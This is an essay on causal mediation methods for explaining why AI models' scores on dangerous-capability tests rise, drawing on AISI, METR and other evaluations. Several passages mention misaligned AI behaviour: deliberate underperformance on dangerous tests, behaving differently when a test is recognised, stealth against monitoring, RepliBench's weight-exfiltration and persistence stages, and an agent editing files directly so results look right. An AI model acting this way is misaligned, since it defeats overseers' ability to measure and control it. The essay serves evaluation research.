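The most widely used version of the assumptions is sequential ignorability, which Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, set out for psychologists. Let X be whatever evaluators know about a task before a model attempts it, such as its type or length, and read ⊥ as "is independent of". Which model attempts a task must have nothing to do with how well either model would plan or perform on it:

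{Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A, given X

Evaluators can meet this condition by giving both models the same tasks, tools and token budget. The condition fails if the old model's records come from last year's easier tasks.

The other condition concerns the plans. Among one model's runs on tasks with the same X, sound and unsound plans must fall as if by lottery:

Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a), given A = a and X

Each model must also have some chance of writing a sound or an unsound plan for every kind of task. If the new model never writes an unsound plan for a short task, we can't estimate from its records how well it would do with one, and the mediation formula uses that estimate.

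Running both models on identical tasks does not randomly assign their plans. Imai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with JOBS II, a trial that randomly assigned 1,801 unemployed Americans either to workshops on job-search skills or to a booklet of tips. The researchers thought the workshops would reduce depression by making people more confident about looking for work. Random assignment makes the comparison between workshop and booklet fair, but the trial did not randomly assign confidence. People who became more confident may have had other advantages that also protected them from depression. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) warn psychologists that mediation analyses of non-experimental data are likely to be biased for this kind of reason, and that experiments don't remove every threat either.

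In AI evaluation, the obvious confounder is task difficulty. Suppose plans have no effect on success, and the old model succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. It writes sound plans for 60% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its runs with sound plans succeed 65% of the time and its other runs 40%, because most of the sound plans belong to easy tasks. If the new model writes sound plans for 80% of tasks instead of 40%, the mediation formula gives an effect of 0.25 × 0.4, or 10 percentage points, for planning, even though the true effect is zero.

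Comparing only tasks of similar difficulty would remove this error, if evaluators can measure difficulty. The usual measure is the time a human expert needs. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite and relies on estimates for the rest. It also notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. Adjusting for human time therefore leaves some of the confounding in place, and nobody can tell from the records how much.

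### Confounders that the upgrade itself changes

Difficulty is fixed before any model starts, but the upgrade improves context handling, meaning how well a model keeps track of relevant information over a long run. Context handling affects both the plan and how well the model carries it out, so evaluators who ignore it will mistake some of its effect on the score for an effect of planning. But if they compare only runs with equal context handling, as they could with difficulty, they hold part of the upgrade's effect fixed. Imai and colleagues therefore allow only characteristics from before the treatment into X.

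Measuring context handling isn't enough, as an example shows. Suppose a model writes a sound plan exactly when it retains the relevant information, and also needs that information to carry out the plan. The old model retains it on 50% of tasks and the new one on 75%. When they have both a sound plan and the information, the old model succeeds half the time and the new one always succeeds, so their scores are 25% and 75%.

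To find the natural direct effect, the evaluators need to know how often the new model would succeed with the old model's plans, which is the share of tasks on which both models retain the information. If the new model retains it on every task where the old one does, the share is 50% and the direct effect is 25 points. If the models tend to lose it on different tasks, the share can be as low as 25%, which makes the direct effect zero. Each model's averages are the same in both cases, even if experimenters fix the plan or the context handling, so the plan could account for anything from half to all of the 50-point gain.

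Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved the general result. An effect along chosen paths can't be identified, even from every possible experiment that sets variables to fixed values, if a chosen path passes through a variable that also affects the outcome along an excluded path. Their example is AZT, an AIDS drug that in their model can cause pneumonia and headaches. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as often as they would have without it. No such experiment can answer this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and by leading patients to take antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches in this model affect survival only by leading patients to take painkillers.

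Context handling plays the same role here as the pneumonia. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* that such a confounder is itself a candidate mediator. Evaluators can therefore treat context handling and planning as a single mediator and estimate their joint effect, but this doesn't give a separate figure for planning.

### The cross-world assumption

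The lottery condition also requires that whether the *old* model would plan a task soundly be unrelated to whether the *new* model would succeed on it with a given plan, because a′ in the formula may be a different model from a. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) lists this requirement separately as cross-world independence and calls it the stronger assumption because no physical experiment can ensure it.

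Context handling violates the cross-world assumption, but so can variables that aren't confounders in the ordinary sense. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, imagine a gene that damages the knees of older people and also makes surgical wounds scar badly. Without a knee replacement, the gene slows walking but causes no surgical scar. With one, the gene doesn't affect the artificial joint, but the scar lowers quality of life. Among patients who had surgery, the gene doesn't affect walking speed, and among those who didn't, it affects quality of life only by slowing them down. The data show no confounding in either group, yet the mediation formula gives the wrong answer.

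Something similar could happen with long task descriptions. Suppose the old model cuts them off and plans badly, but then works only from its plan, so the description's length doesn't affect how well it carries the plan out. The new model plans equally well at any length, but it rereads the description at every step and sometimes runs out of tokens. Half the tasks have long descriptions. The old model writes sound plans for 80% of the short ones and none of the long ones, and the new model completes 100% of sound plans on short ones and 80% on long ones. The old model's planning rate averages 0.4 and the new model's completion rate averages 0.9, as in the original example, so the mediation formula again gives 0.36 for the new model's success rate with the old model's plans. The true rate is 0.40, because the old model's sound plans are all for short tasks, where the new model always completes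 a sound plan.

Without the cross-world assumption, analysts can calculate bounds, the range of values consistent with the data. Andrews and Didelez give a formula for the bounds on the natural direct effect when the upgrade, the plan and the outcome each have two values. In the example, the new model fails on 10% of tasks when given sound plans. The 40% of tasks that the old model plans soundly might include all of those failures or none of them, so the new model's success rate with the old model's plans is between 0.30 and 0.40. Subtracting the old model's success rate of 0.20 gives the middle row below.

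| What the evaluators assume | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|
| Both models faced the same tasks under the same conditions | −0.08 to 0.80 |
| Also, no confounding of plans and success within either model's runs | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Also, cross-world independence | 0.16 |

The range in the first row is so wide because the records alone don't show that an unsound plan would have failed on the tasks that the new model planned soundly. Good test practice guarantees only that the models are compared fairly, and that condition alone allows almost any answer. Most of the narrowing comes from assuming that plans are unconfounded.

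Dividing the upgrade into components (separable effects) runs into the same difficulty as dividing the score (natural effects). *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of effect have exactly the same bounds when only the treatment is random and hidden confounders may exist. The only remaining advantage of separable effects is that a later four-group trial could in principle check their assumptions.

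### Two models, or thousands of runs

Even without any confounding, two models are too few to divide a gain among several sub-skills. Suppose the new model scores 2 points higher on a planning test, 3 higher on a knowledge test and 1 higher on an execution test, and solves 40 percentage points more tasks. With slopes b₁, b₂ and b₃ for the three sub-skills and c for everything else, the data give one equation:

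40 = 2b₁ + 3b₂ + b₃ + c

Setting b₁ to 20 and the other slopes to zero fits the data perfectly and attributes the whole gain to planning. Setting b₂ to 13.3 and the others to zero fits just as well and attributes the whole gain to knowledge. Any split between the two also fits. Repeating the tests makes the estimates of 2, 3, 1 and 40 more precise but still doesn't determine the slopes.

More models would add more equations, but models built on the same base model share strengths that can look like the effect of one sub-skill in a regression. A single trend is much easier to estimate than several slopes. AISI's pre-Mythos estimate was that cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, and leaving out one model at a time only moved it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The stability of that estimate gives no information about what caused the rise.

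Evaluators can get thousands of data points by treating each task or run as a unit. But the regression then estimates the effect of planning from differences between tasks, and differences in difficulty bias that estimate. It is safer to compare repeated runs of one model on one task, where difficulty is constant. If the model writes its plan before doing anything else, the plans differ only because the model samples its words at random, which is close to random assignment. If it explores the target system first, a lucky discovery can improve both the plan and the rest of the run.

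But each run draws a whole plan at random. A plan rated higher for soundness may also happen to mention a useful fact, and the regression then attributes the fact's effect to soundness. Comparisons within a task also require both successes and failures. AISI's narrow suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completes all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token cap, so its runs on those tasks include no failures that differences between plans could explain.

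Small numbers of runs add chance error. The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. If they were equally good, with nine successes in twenty attempts overall, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence that it had improved, but any division of the difference on The Last Ones among sub-skills would mostly reflect noise.

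### An inaccurate planning test

A planning test measures planning with some error, because of unclear questions, inconsistent grading or luck. Its reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences. In a linear model, random error in the mediator shrinks the slope from mediator to outcome in proportion to the reliability.

Suppose an upgrade raises a score by 40 points, 20 through planning and 20 directly, and the planning test has a reliability of 0.7 among runs of the same model version. The error doesn't bias the estimate of how much the upgrade improved planning, because it averages out. The slope from planning to the score falls to 0.7 of its true value:

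estimated indirect effect = a × 0.7b = 0.7 × 20 = 14

estimated direct effect = 40 − 14 = 26

The estimate assigns six points of planning's effect to "everything else", and more runs won't correct this. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, a methods paper from genetic epidemiology, found that simulations also underestimated the mediated effect when a continuous mediator contained random error.

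If evaluators know the reliability, they can correct for measurement error. Hayes, a psychologist at the University of Calgary, recommends errors-in-variables regression, which builds the reliability into the estimate. In this simple case, that means dividing 14 by 0.7, which gives 20 points. The correction requires the reliability within each model version, because the regression already accounts for the difference between versions. Suppose the real variance within each version is 7, the error variance is 3, and the two versions' average scores differ by 6 points. Pooling equal numbers of runs from both adds 9 to the real variance, so the reliability appears to be 16/19, or 0.84. Dividing by that gives 16.6 points instead of 20.

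The correction also assumes that measurement errors are unrelated to the outcome. If graders see that a run succeeded before they rate its plan, they will probably rate the plan generously, which can inflate the indirect effect. When several sub-skills improve together, an inaccurate planning test can also shift credit from planning to a more accurately measured sub-skill, such as knowledge, so the ranking of the sub-skills may depend on which has the best test.

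### Problems particular to AI models

Training scale, the computing power and data used to train a model, tends to raise every sub-skill at once. Even if only better knowledge improved the final score, a regression across models would still show a strong "effect" of planning if it included planning but left out knowledge. When evaluators compare a model with its upgrade, scale is part of the cause being studied, so the comparison of total scores remains fair, but they never see one sub-skill change alone.

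Leaked test items are harder to detect. If the new model's training data included a task's solution, the model can recite it, and the run will show both an excellent plan and a success. Memory of the solution is then a confounder that the upgrade changed, just like context handling. Giving the plan to the old model doesn't remove the problem, because the plan contains the leaked answer. If leaks produced 10 points of a gain, evaluators who ran this experiment could attribute all 10 to planning. They need unpublished tasks or new variants of old ones.

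The evidence on effect size is clearest for token budgets. The larger budget raised AISI's time-horizon estimates from about 2 hours to about 14 and changed which failures were left to explain. With the 2.5-million-token cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and without the cap it did the same on the sixth. An analyst might have attributed its failures on the sixth task to poor execution when the model had run out of tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects performance would still improve with more.

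Under a cap, tokens used for planning are also unavailable for execution, so good plans will appear less useful than they would with a larger budget. But when AISI removed the cap, success rates became too high for it to calculate time horizons, and a mediation analysis would also have few failures to work with. It is best to repeat the analysis with several budgets and different tools, and report how the division changes. Tools matter because a better debugger can compensate for weak execution in one model and add little to another.

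Refusals create a false link between plans and success if graders record them as failures with no sound plan. Suppose a model refuses 20% of runs. In the remaining runs, half the plans are sound, and half the runs succeed whether or not the plan is sound. Runs with sound plans then succeed 50% of the time, while all other runs, including refusals, succeed 33% of the time, so sound plans appear to raise the success rate by 17 points when they have no effect.

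Dropping the refused runs removes that link but can leave the two models with different sets of tasks, for example if the old model refuses the most dangerous-looking tasks and the new one does not. Refusal is what Schuler and colleagues call a collider, a common result of two variables, in this case the model and how dangerous the task looks. They advise against selecting data on a collider because it distorts the relation between its causes. Evaluators can restrict the comparison to tasks that neither model refused, or disable the safeguards in both, as AISI did for Zero Energy.

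A model that deliberately underperforms does worse on a test than it could, for instance because it treats a high score on dangerous tasks as undesirable. Suppose better planning would add 15 points and better execution 25, but the new model holds back enough to lose 30, so the measured gain is 10. An evaluator who correctly credits planning with 15 points is left with a direct effect of −5 and may conclude that execution got worse. Reruns won't reveal this error if the model holds back in the same way each time. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks might expose the error if it restores the lost points.

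A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is a problem even if it isn't trying to score badly. A short planning quiz is easy to recognise as a test, while a long run in a simulated company network looks more like ordinary work. The evaluators would then measure the mediator under one kind of behaviour and the outcome under another. They can reduce this problem by taking the plan from the same run as the outcome, and they can check for it by seeing whether the division changes when they make the test more or less obvious.

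Developers also have to run every test on the same checkpoint. If a developer measures planning on an early checkpoint and cyberattack success on a later one, the two results reflect different upgrades.

### What resetting a model makes possible

In 1992 Robins and Greenland wrote that checking the cross-world assumption in people would take a "crossover trial without carryover effects" (quoted by Andrews and Didelez). A researcher would observe a person with the treatment, return everything to how it was before, and then observe the same person without it. This is rarely possible, because people remember, learn and recover. Researchers often randomise the order of the conditions and assume that the after-effects cancel out, but *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) says this assumption is often overly optimistic.

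A language model doesn't remember an earlier run unless someone gives it the records. Evaluators can start a fresh copy with the same weights on the same task as often as they like, and they can run the old model alongside the new one. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) proposed a crossover design that suits this situation well, although it was conceived with human subjects in mind. Each subject first gets one treatment, and the experimenter records the mediator and the outcome. The subject then gets the other treatment, with the mediator set to its value from the first round.

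For a model upgrade, the old model writes a plan for a task and attempts it, and then the new model attempts the same task with the old model's plan. In a second pair of runs, the new model writes the plan and attempts the task, and then the old model attempts it with the new model's plan. The differences between the average scores give the total indirect effect (0.36 in the planning example) and the pure indirect effect (0.20).

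The experiment measures the mixed rates directly, so it does not require assuming cross-world independence. In the example with long task descriptions, it would find the true rate of 0.40 for the new model with old plans, where the mediation formula gives 0.36. It would also settle the context-handling example by showing how often both models retain the information on the same tasks. The theorem of Avin and colleagues still holds, but it concerns experiments that set variables to fixed values. This experiment instead gives the new model the plan that the old model wrote for the same task.

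The most important remaining assumption is what Imai and colleagues call consistency, which means that a mediator the experimenter assigns has the same effect as an identical one that arose naturally. A model might follow its own plan flexibly but a supplied one rigidly, give the supplied plan less weight, or lack the unwritten reasoning behind it. Evaluators can test for this by copying the new model's own plan into a fresh run and checking that the success rate stays at 0.72. If it drops to 0.65, supplying the plan lowers the rate by 7 points, and a comparison with the old model's plans should use 0.65 as the baseline. Even if the rate stays at 0.72, the new model might still treat another model's plans differently from its own.

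The reset also has to be complete, because files left on the target machine, a shared memory store or a changed password would carry over to the next run. Runs that share a network at the same time can interfere with each other, as JOBS II participants would have if some had lived in the same household. A model writes a different plan each time, so one plan per task is a small sample. Evaluators should collect several from each model and use each plan only on the task it was written for.

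The most serious limit is that the experiment can only transfer a product, such as a plan, between models. Execution has no comparable document, so it can't be transferred this way. If the new model's plan includes facts that the old model lacked, the experiment transfers knowledge along with planning.

### When evaluators can't swap the mediator

If evaluators can set the mediator but can't match it to what the other model would have produced, they might use what Imai and colleagues call a parallel design. In one experiment they vary only the model, and in another they vary the model and also assign sound or unsound plans at random. However, *Learning about Causal Mechanisms* (2011) warns that randomising both the treatment and the intermediate variable can't identify a mechanism. The upgrade may improve plans only on tasks where plans make no difference, as in Miles's counterexample.

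The parallel design also requires the assumption that a better plan helps both models equally on every task. If so, the indirect effect is the total effect minus the average direct effect in the experiment with assigned plans. The assumption is false in the planning example, where a sound plan adds 0.50 to the old model's chance of success and 0.90 to the new model's. If the evaluators assign sound plans to half the runs, the average direct effect is 0.20 and the calculation gives an indirect effect of 0.52 − 0.20 = 0.32, which matches neither true value. If they assign sound plans to 80% of the runs, the calculation gives 0.20.

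Evaluators can at least test whether the averages differ. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment by Knoch and colleagues on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The experimenters used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region in the player who responds. The disruption had a smaller effect when offers were fair than when they were unfair, so the assumption was unreasonable there. Equal averages wouldn't have proved the assumption, because opposite differences between individuals can cancel out.

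Experimenters often cannot set the mediator directly, so Imai and colleagues propose encouragement designs, in which the experimenter randomly pushes the mediator in one direction. An evaluator might tell the model, in a random half of the runs, to check its plan twice before starting. This gives information only about tasks where the instruction changes the plan, and only if the instruction affects the score in no other way. That condition may fail because a model that checks its plan twice may also become more careful in general, and it will have fewer tokens left for the task.

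### Sensitivity analysis

Where evaluators have only test records, they can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result. Imai, Keele and Tingley do this for linear models with ρ, the correlation between the unexplained part of the mediator and the unexplained part of the outcome. If nothing confounds the two, ρ is zero. Leaving out background characteristics and writing a for the improvement in plan quality, s_M and s_Y for the standard deviations of plan quality and score within a model version, and r for the correlation between them, the formula is:

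indirect effect = a × (s_Y / s_M) × {r − ρ√[(1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²)]}

Suppose the score is the percentage of steps completed on a cyber range. The upgrade improves plans by 2 points, s_M is 2, s_Y is 40 and r is 0.5.

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 27.1 |
| 0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

The effect disappears when ρ equals r, because confounding then accounts for the whole observed correlation between plans and scores. Weak confounding is therefore enough to explain a weak correlation, however many runs the evaluators have.

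In JOBS II, the estimated effect through confidence was a drop of 0.016 on a five-point depression scale. It disappears at a ρ of −0.165 or −0.245, depending on which group's condition the analyst holds fixed, and the 95% confidence intervals include zero at −0.06 and −0.09. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) analysed a more robust result in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*. Students watched one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, one presenting it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers examined whether concern about public order explained the effect of this framing on tolerance for the Klan. Political ideology could influence both attitudes, but ρ would have to reach 0.48 for the estimated effect to disappear.

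No general threshold separates a safe value of ρ from a dangerous one, but AI evaluators can estimate ρ by swapping plans on a sample of tasks and comparing the result with the estimate from ordinary records. If the estimate is 20 points from the records and 13 from the swaps, a ρ of about 0.2 would account for the difference. Evaluators could then use that value for similar tasks where swapping plans is impractical, as long as the two sets of tasks have similar confounders.

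## What sub-task scores and transcripts show

Evaluators already publish evidence about why scores rise that is simpler than plan swaps. Some score models separately on each part of a dangerous task. Others read the records of failed runs and label what went wrong, or name the improvements they think raised the scores.

### Testing each component separately

AISI's RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, splits autonomous replication into four components: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on other machines, and staying there. Its 20 families of tasks cover each component separately, so a model that can't obtain money still attempts the later components.

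Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models that AISI first tested, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@10 equals 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches 50% when p is 6.7%. A model that passed each of four independent components 6.7% of the time would complete the chain about once in 50,000 attempts.

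A count of families above 50% is also a poor guide to what improved. The count goes up by one if the single-attempt success rate rises from 6% to 8% in one family, but stays the same if it rises from 10% to 90% in another. To explain a rise, evaluators need both models' single-attempt success rates on each component.

How much each component contributes to a rise in the overall score also depends on how the components are combined. Suppose, for illustration, that the rise from 5% to 60% on AISI's self-replication tests came from four stages that all started at 5%, with the two early stages rising to 95% and the two late ones to 25%. The average would then be 60%, and the early stages would account for 82% of its rise. The chance of completing all four stages would rise from about 1 in 160,000 to 5.6%, and the early stages would account for 65% of that increase on a log scale.

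Comparing scores on two versions of the same task can isolate a single step. In one of AISI's biology tests, a model must retrieve DNA sequences from an online database. The easy version tells the model which entries to fetch, and the hard version leaves the model to work that out. If a new model scores higher than its predecessor only on the hard version, it has probably become better at working out which entries it needs. AISI found that models could retrieve sequences from high-level instructions by late 2025 but still struggled to complete a whole design.

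Google DeepMind uses a similar split for the risk that a model evades human oversight. In 2025 it published five tests of stealth (getting around monitoring) and eleven of situational awareness (reasoning about itself and how people are using it). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* now has one tracked capability level covering both. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on that model's release, says Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in machine learning research and misalignment but gave few details. Without a score for each component, outsiders can't tell whether a model has become stealthier or only more aware of its situation, and the two need different safeguards.

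### Stages that few runs reach

When a test's stages run in order, evaluators see the later stages only in runs that pass the earlier ones. Suppose an old model passes stage 1 in 20 of 100 runs and stage 2 in 10 of those 20. A new model passes stage 1 in 80 of 100 runs and stage 2 in 40 of those 80. Stage 2 completions have quadrupled, but each model passes stage 2 in half the runs that reach it. A chart of completions by stage would show a large gain at stage 2, though that gain may come entirely from better performance at stage 1.

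The old model's other 80 runs are censored at stage 2, meaning they ended before they could be tested there. The 20 that reached it were probably on easier tasks, while the new model's 80 include harder ones. The equal pass rates therefore don't prove that the two models are equally good at stage 2.

Suppose each run is on a different task, and the new model gets past stage 1 wherever the old one does. It passes stage 2 on 16 of the 20 tasks that both models reach and on 24 of the other 60. On comparable tasks it is much better at stage 2 (80% against 50%), but the harder tasks hide the improvement. Suppose also that the old model, if someone had taken it past stage 1, would have passed stage 2 on 12 of those 60 tasks. The numbers of completed runs are then:

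| | Old stage 2 ability | New stage 2 ability |
|---|---|---|
| Old stage 1 ability | 10 | 16 |
| New stage 1 ability | 22 | 40 |

Of the 30 additional completions, 12 require improving only stage 1, 6 require improving only stage 2, and 12 require improving both. An evaluator who relied on the equal pass rates would have credited all 30 to stage 1.

The new model has 40 passes and 40 failures at stage 2, so the totals alone allow for it having passed all 20 of the shared tasks or none of them. Results for each task would show how many it passed, but not how the old model would have done on the 60 tasks where it never reached stage 2. To find that out, evaluators have to start the old model at stage 2. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because a model that reaches stage 2 by itself has used up tokens and may have learned something useful on the way.

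The same selection happens step by step in long runs. One explanation for models failing on long tasks is a small, constant chance of failure at every step. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, an essay by a co-author of METR's work on time horizons, accepts this as part of the explanation but warns against applying it naively. The failure rate that researchers fit to the data falls as a task goes on.

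The failure rate per step can fall during a task even if the model doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose the chance of failure at each step is 1% for half of the tasks and 10% for the other half, which averages 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining runs is 2.2%, although the chance of failure hasn't changed for any task. A better model has more runs on hard tasks still going at late steps, so its failure rate at those steps can be higher than its predecessor's.

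### METR's labels for failed runs

Transcripts contain detail that stage scores leave out. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers read the transcripts of a random sample of failed runs by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 1106 (a version from November 2023) and the later reasoning model o1, and gave each run one label. The last two columns below convert their counts into failures per 100 attempts, using invented failure rates of 80% for GPT-4 and 50% for o1.

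| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 (31 failed runs) | o1 (32 failed runs) | GPT-4 per 100 attempts | o1 per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | 4 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong mental maths or reasoning | 6 | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 | 21 | 25 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 | 31 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

METR concluded that newer models adapt better to their mistakes, because repeated actions caused over a third of GPT-4's failures but only 2 of o1's. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 0.2% of the time. The changes in planning and reasoning are far too small to support any conclusion.

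METR reports each type of failure as a share of all failures, which can mislead when the number of failures changes. Poor planning accounts for a larger share of o1's failures than of GPT-4's (19% against 13%), but in the invented example o1 makes slightly fewer planning failures per attempt. METR also cautions that o1's failures come from harder tasks, since o1 succeeds on more of the easy ones. That could be why o1 gave up early in half of its failures, though METR thinks this might also be a quirk of the model.

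Giving each run only one label creates another problem. A run that gets stuck repeating a command never reaches the point where the model might have given up. If the new model stops getting stuck, some of those runs will fail later for another reason, and that reason will appear to have become more common. A bad plan may also have led the model to repeat itself.

The comparison's largest weakness is that the two models used different scaffolds. GPT-4 used a basic one that ran a single proposed command at a time. METR gave o1 a scaffold called Triframe because the model seemed to struggle as an agent. At each step, Triframe had o1 propose six commands, three of them ignoring its current plan for variety, then score them and run the best. That procedure alone could stop a model from repeating a failed command. The drop from 12 to 2 is good evidence that the newer agent repeated itself less,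 but not of how much of the change came from the model. METR could find out by running GPT-4 in Triframe.

METR also looked for improvements directly by having contractors read every model's runs on groups of tasks where earlier models did much worse than current ones, including cybersecurity challenges and training machine learning models. This is a sensible way to find hypotheses, but newer models may have improved in the same ways on tasks where their scores didn't rise. Contractors who see only the tasks with large gains can't check for that.

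### How far to trust the labels

METR's appendix on the failure categories doesn't report how often two people would give a run the same label. The same paper does compare people's scores for solutions to problems from one of METR's own software projects. Scores from different project maintainers correlated at 88–91%, while contractors' scores correlated at only 50–60%. Deciding why a run failed probably takes at least as much judgement as deciding whether a solution is good enough.

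Labelling errors usually make a change between models look smaller. Suppose poor planning causes 40% of an old model's failures and 20% of a new one's. If a coder, human or AI, recognises 80% of planning failures and mislabels 10% of other failures as planning failures, the measured shares are 38% and 24%, a drop of 14 points instead of 20. The measured change can be too large or too small if the coder treats the two models differently, for example because the newer one explains its actions more persuasively. Hiding each model's name from the coder would help, though a distinctive writing style may still reveal it.

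Even if coders agree perfectly that a mistake occurred in a failed run, the mistake may not have caused the failure. An easy check is to code successful runs as well. If a model repeats failed commands in 40% of its failures and also in 40% of its successes, repetition probably isn't causing the failures.

### Transcript studies from 2026

Later studies classify many more mistakes and try to separate causes from consequences. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorts 6,967 mistakes by AI agents into 88 categories and marks each as either an originating fault or the result of an earlier mistake.

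| Family of mistakes | Number | Share of all mistakes | Originating faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 3,144 | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning and strategy | 1,674 | 24.0% | 46% |

Execution mistakes outnumber planning mistakes by 1.9 to 1. Among originating mistakes, the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1 (about 1,100 to 770), because execution mistakes more often result from something that went wrong earlier. Counting every mistake would therefore overstate the benefit of better execution. But deciding which mistake came first is a causal judgement. The most direct way to test it would be to correct the first mistake and rerun the task from that point.

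The totals also depend on how researchers divide the sub-skills. Choosing the wrong tool counts as an execution mistake in this study, but METR put it in the same category as poor planning, so the two studies' counts of "planning" failures aren't comparable.

Counting mistakes also gives more weight to runs that go badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent takes, since repeated failures can turn a twenty-step task into eighty steps. If each of the 60 wasted steps counts as a mistake, one bad run counts as much as 60 runs with one mistake each. Giving each run the same weight is better for explaining a change in success rates.

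*OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI systems as long-term personal assistants, relies less on coders' judgement. It groups failures by whether the system had gathered all the designated facts before the deadline, which separates failures to find information from failures to act on it. Two of the six systems succeeded in almost the same number of attempts, 208 and 206 out of 576, but on different tasks. The difference of two is therefore the net result of gains and losses that nearly cancel out. Across all six systems, 64.8% of the failures were on tasks that the same system failed in all three of its runs, and bad luck is unlikely to explain most of those.

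*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks in ordinary computer programs, shows that failures can fit poorly into the categories of planning, knowledge and execution. It reports five recurring problems: losing track of information, acting too late on a changing screen, not knowing the field or its usual workflow, failing to check results, and drifting from earlier constraints and decisions. In most cases the agent had seen the information it needed but lost track of it. An evaluator with only three labels would have to assign such a failure to one of them, even though the underlying problem is context handling.

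The study also found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fail in different ways. GPT-5.5 often bypasses the program it is supposed to use and edits the underlying files or data directly, which can produce a result that looks right but isn't. A labelling scheme built from one developer's models may therefore miss the typical failures of another's.

### Explanations that name several causes

AISI's explanations of rising scores are mostly informal. It attributes faster work on biological design mainly to agentic abilities, such as finding information without help and using specialised tools. For longer tasks in general, it thinks better reasoning and better scaffolds are probably interacting, but it doesn't estimate the size of the interaction.

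The security company Irregular gives a similar explanation for a much sharper rise. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the average score on its hardest private challenges stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late that year. Irregular credits better reasoning, better training data, and better scaffolding and tools. Each point on its chart averages the best models of the time, run with the scaffolds Irregular was using then, so the chart can't separate the effects of these three factors.

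A model's scores on hard tasks can rise suddenly without a new ability. Suppose a hard challenge needs five independent steps. If a model's success rate on each step goes from 50% to 90%, its success rate on the whole challenge goes from 3% to 59%. Irregular sorts its challenges into easy, medium and hard, and a general improvement in reliability could produce a jump in the hard group without any change in the mix of skills. Scores for each skill would be more informative here than scores for each difficulty level.

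Irregular also reports that the models of late 2025 generally wrote correct commands and read logs well, but struggled to keep to a strategy over thousands of interactions, remember the state of a network, and change course when an approach failed. OpenAI's Astra models solved Zero Energy about a year later, so these abilities have probably improved. But the older models' weaknesses only suggest where the gain might have come from.

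AISI and Irregular name likely causes here without estimating a direct or an indirect effect for any of them.

### METR's explanation of faster progress at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Both figures concern the pace at which new models improve, not one model's score on one dangerous task.

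Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news account, describes the evidence METR used. METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, and its combined effort came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. The team spoke with about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal figures for test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

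| Analysis | Pace relative to March 2024 – October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range over other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

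The 80% is a share of this uncertain speedup. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI's help adds 0.8 of the old pace, and without that help Anthropic would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI's help adds 0.32 of the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

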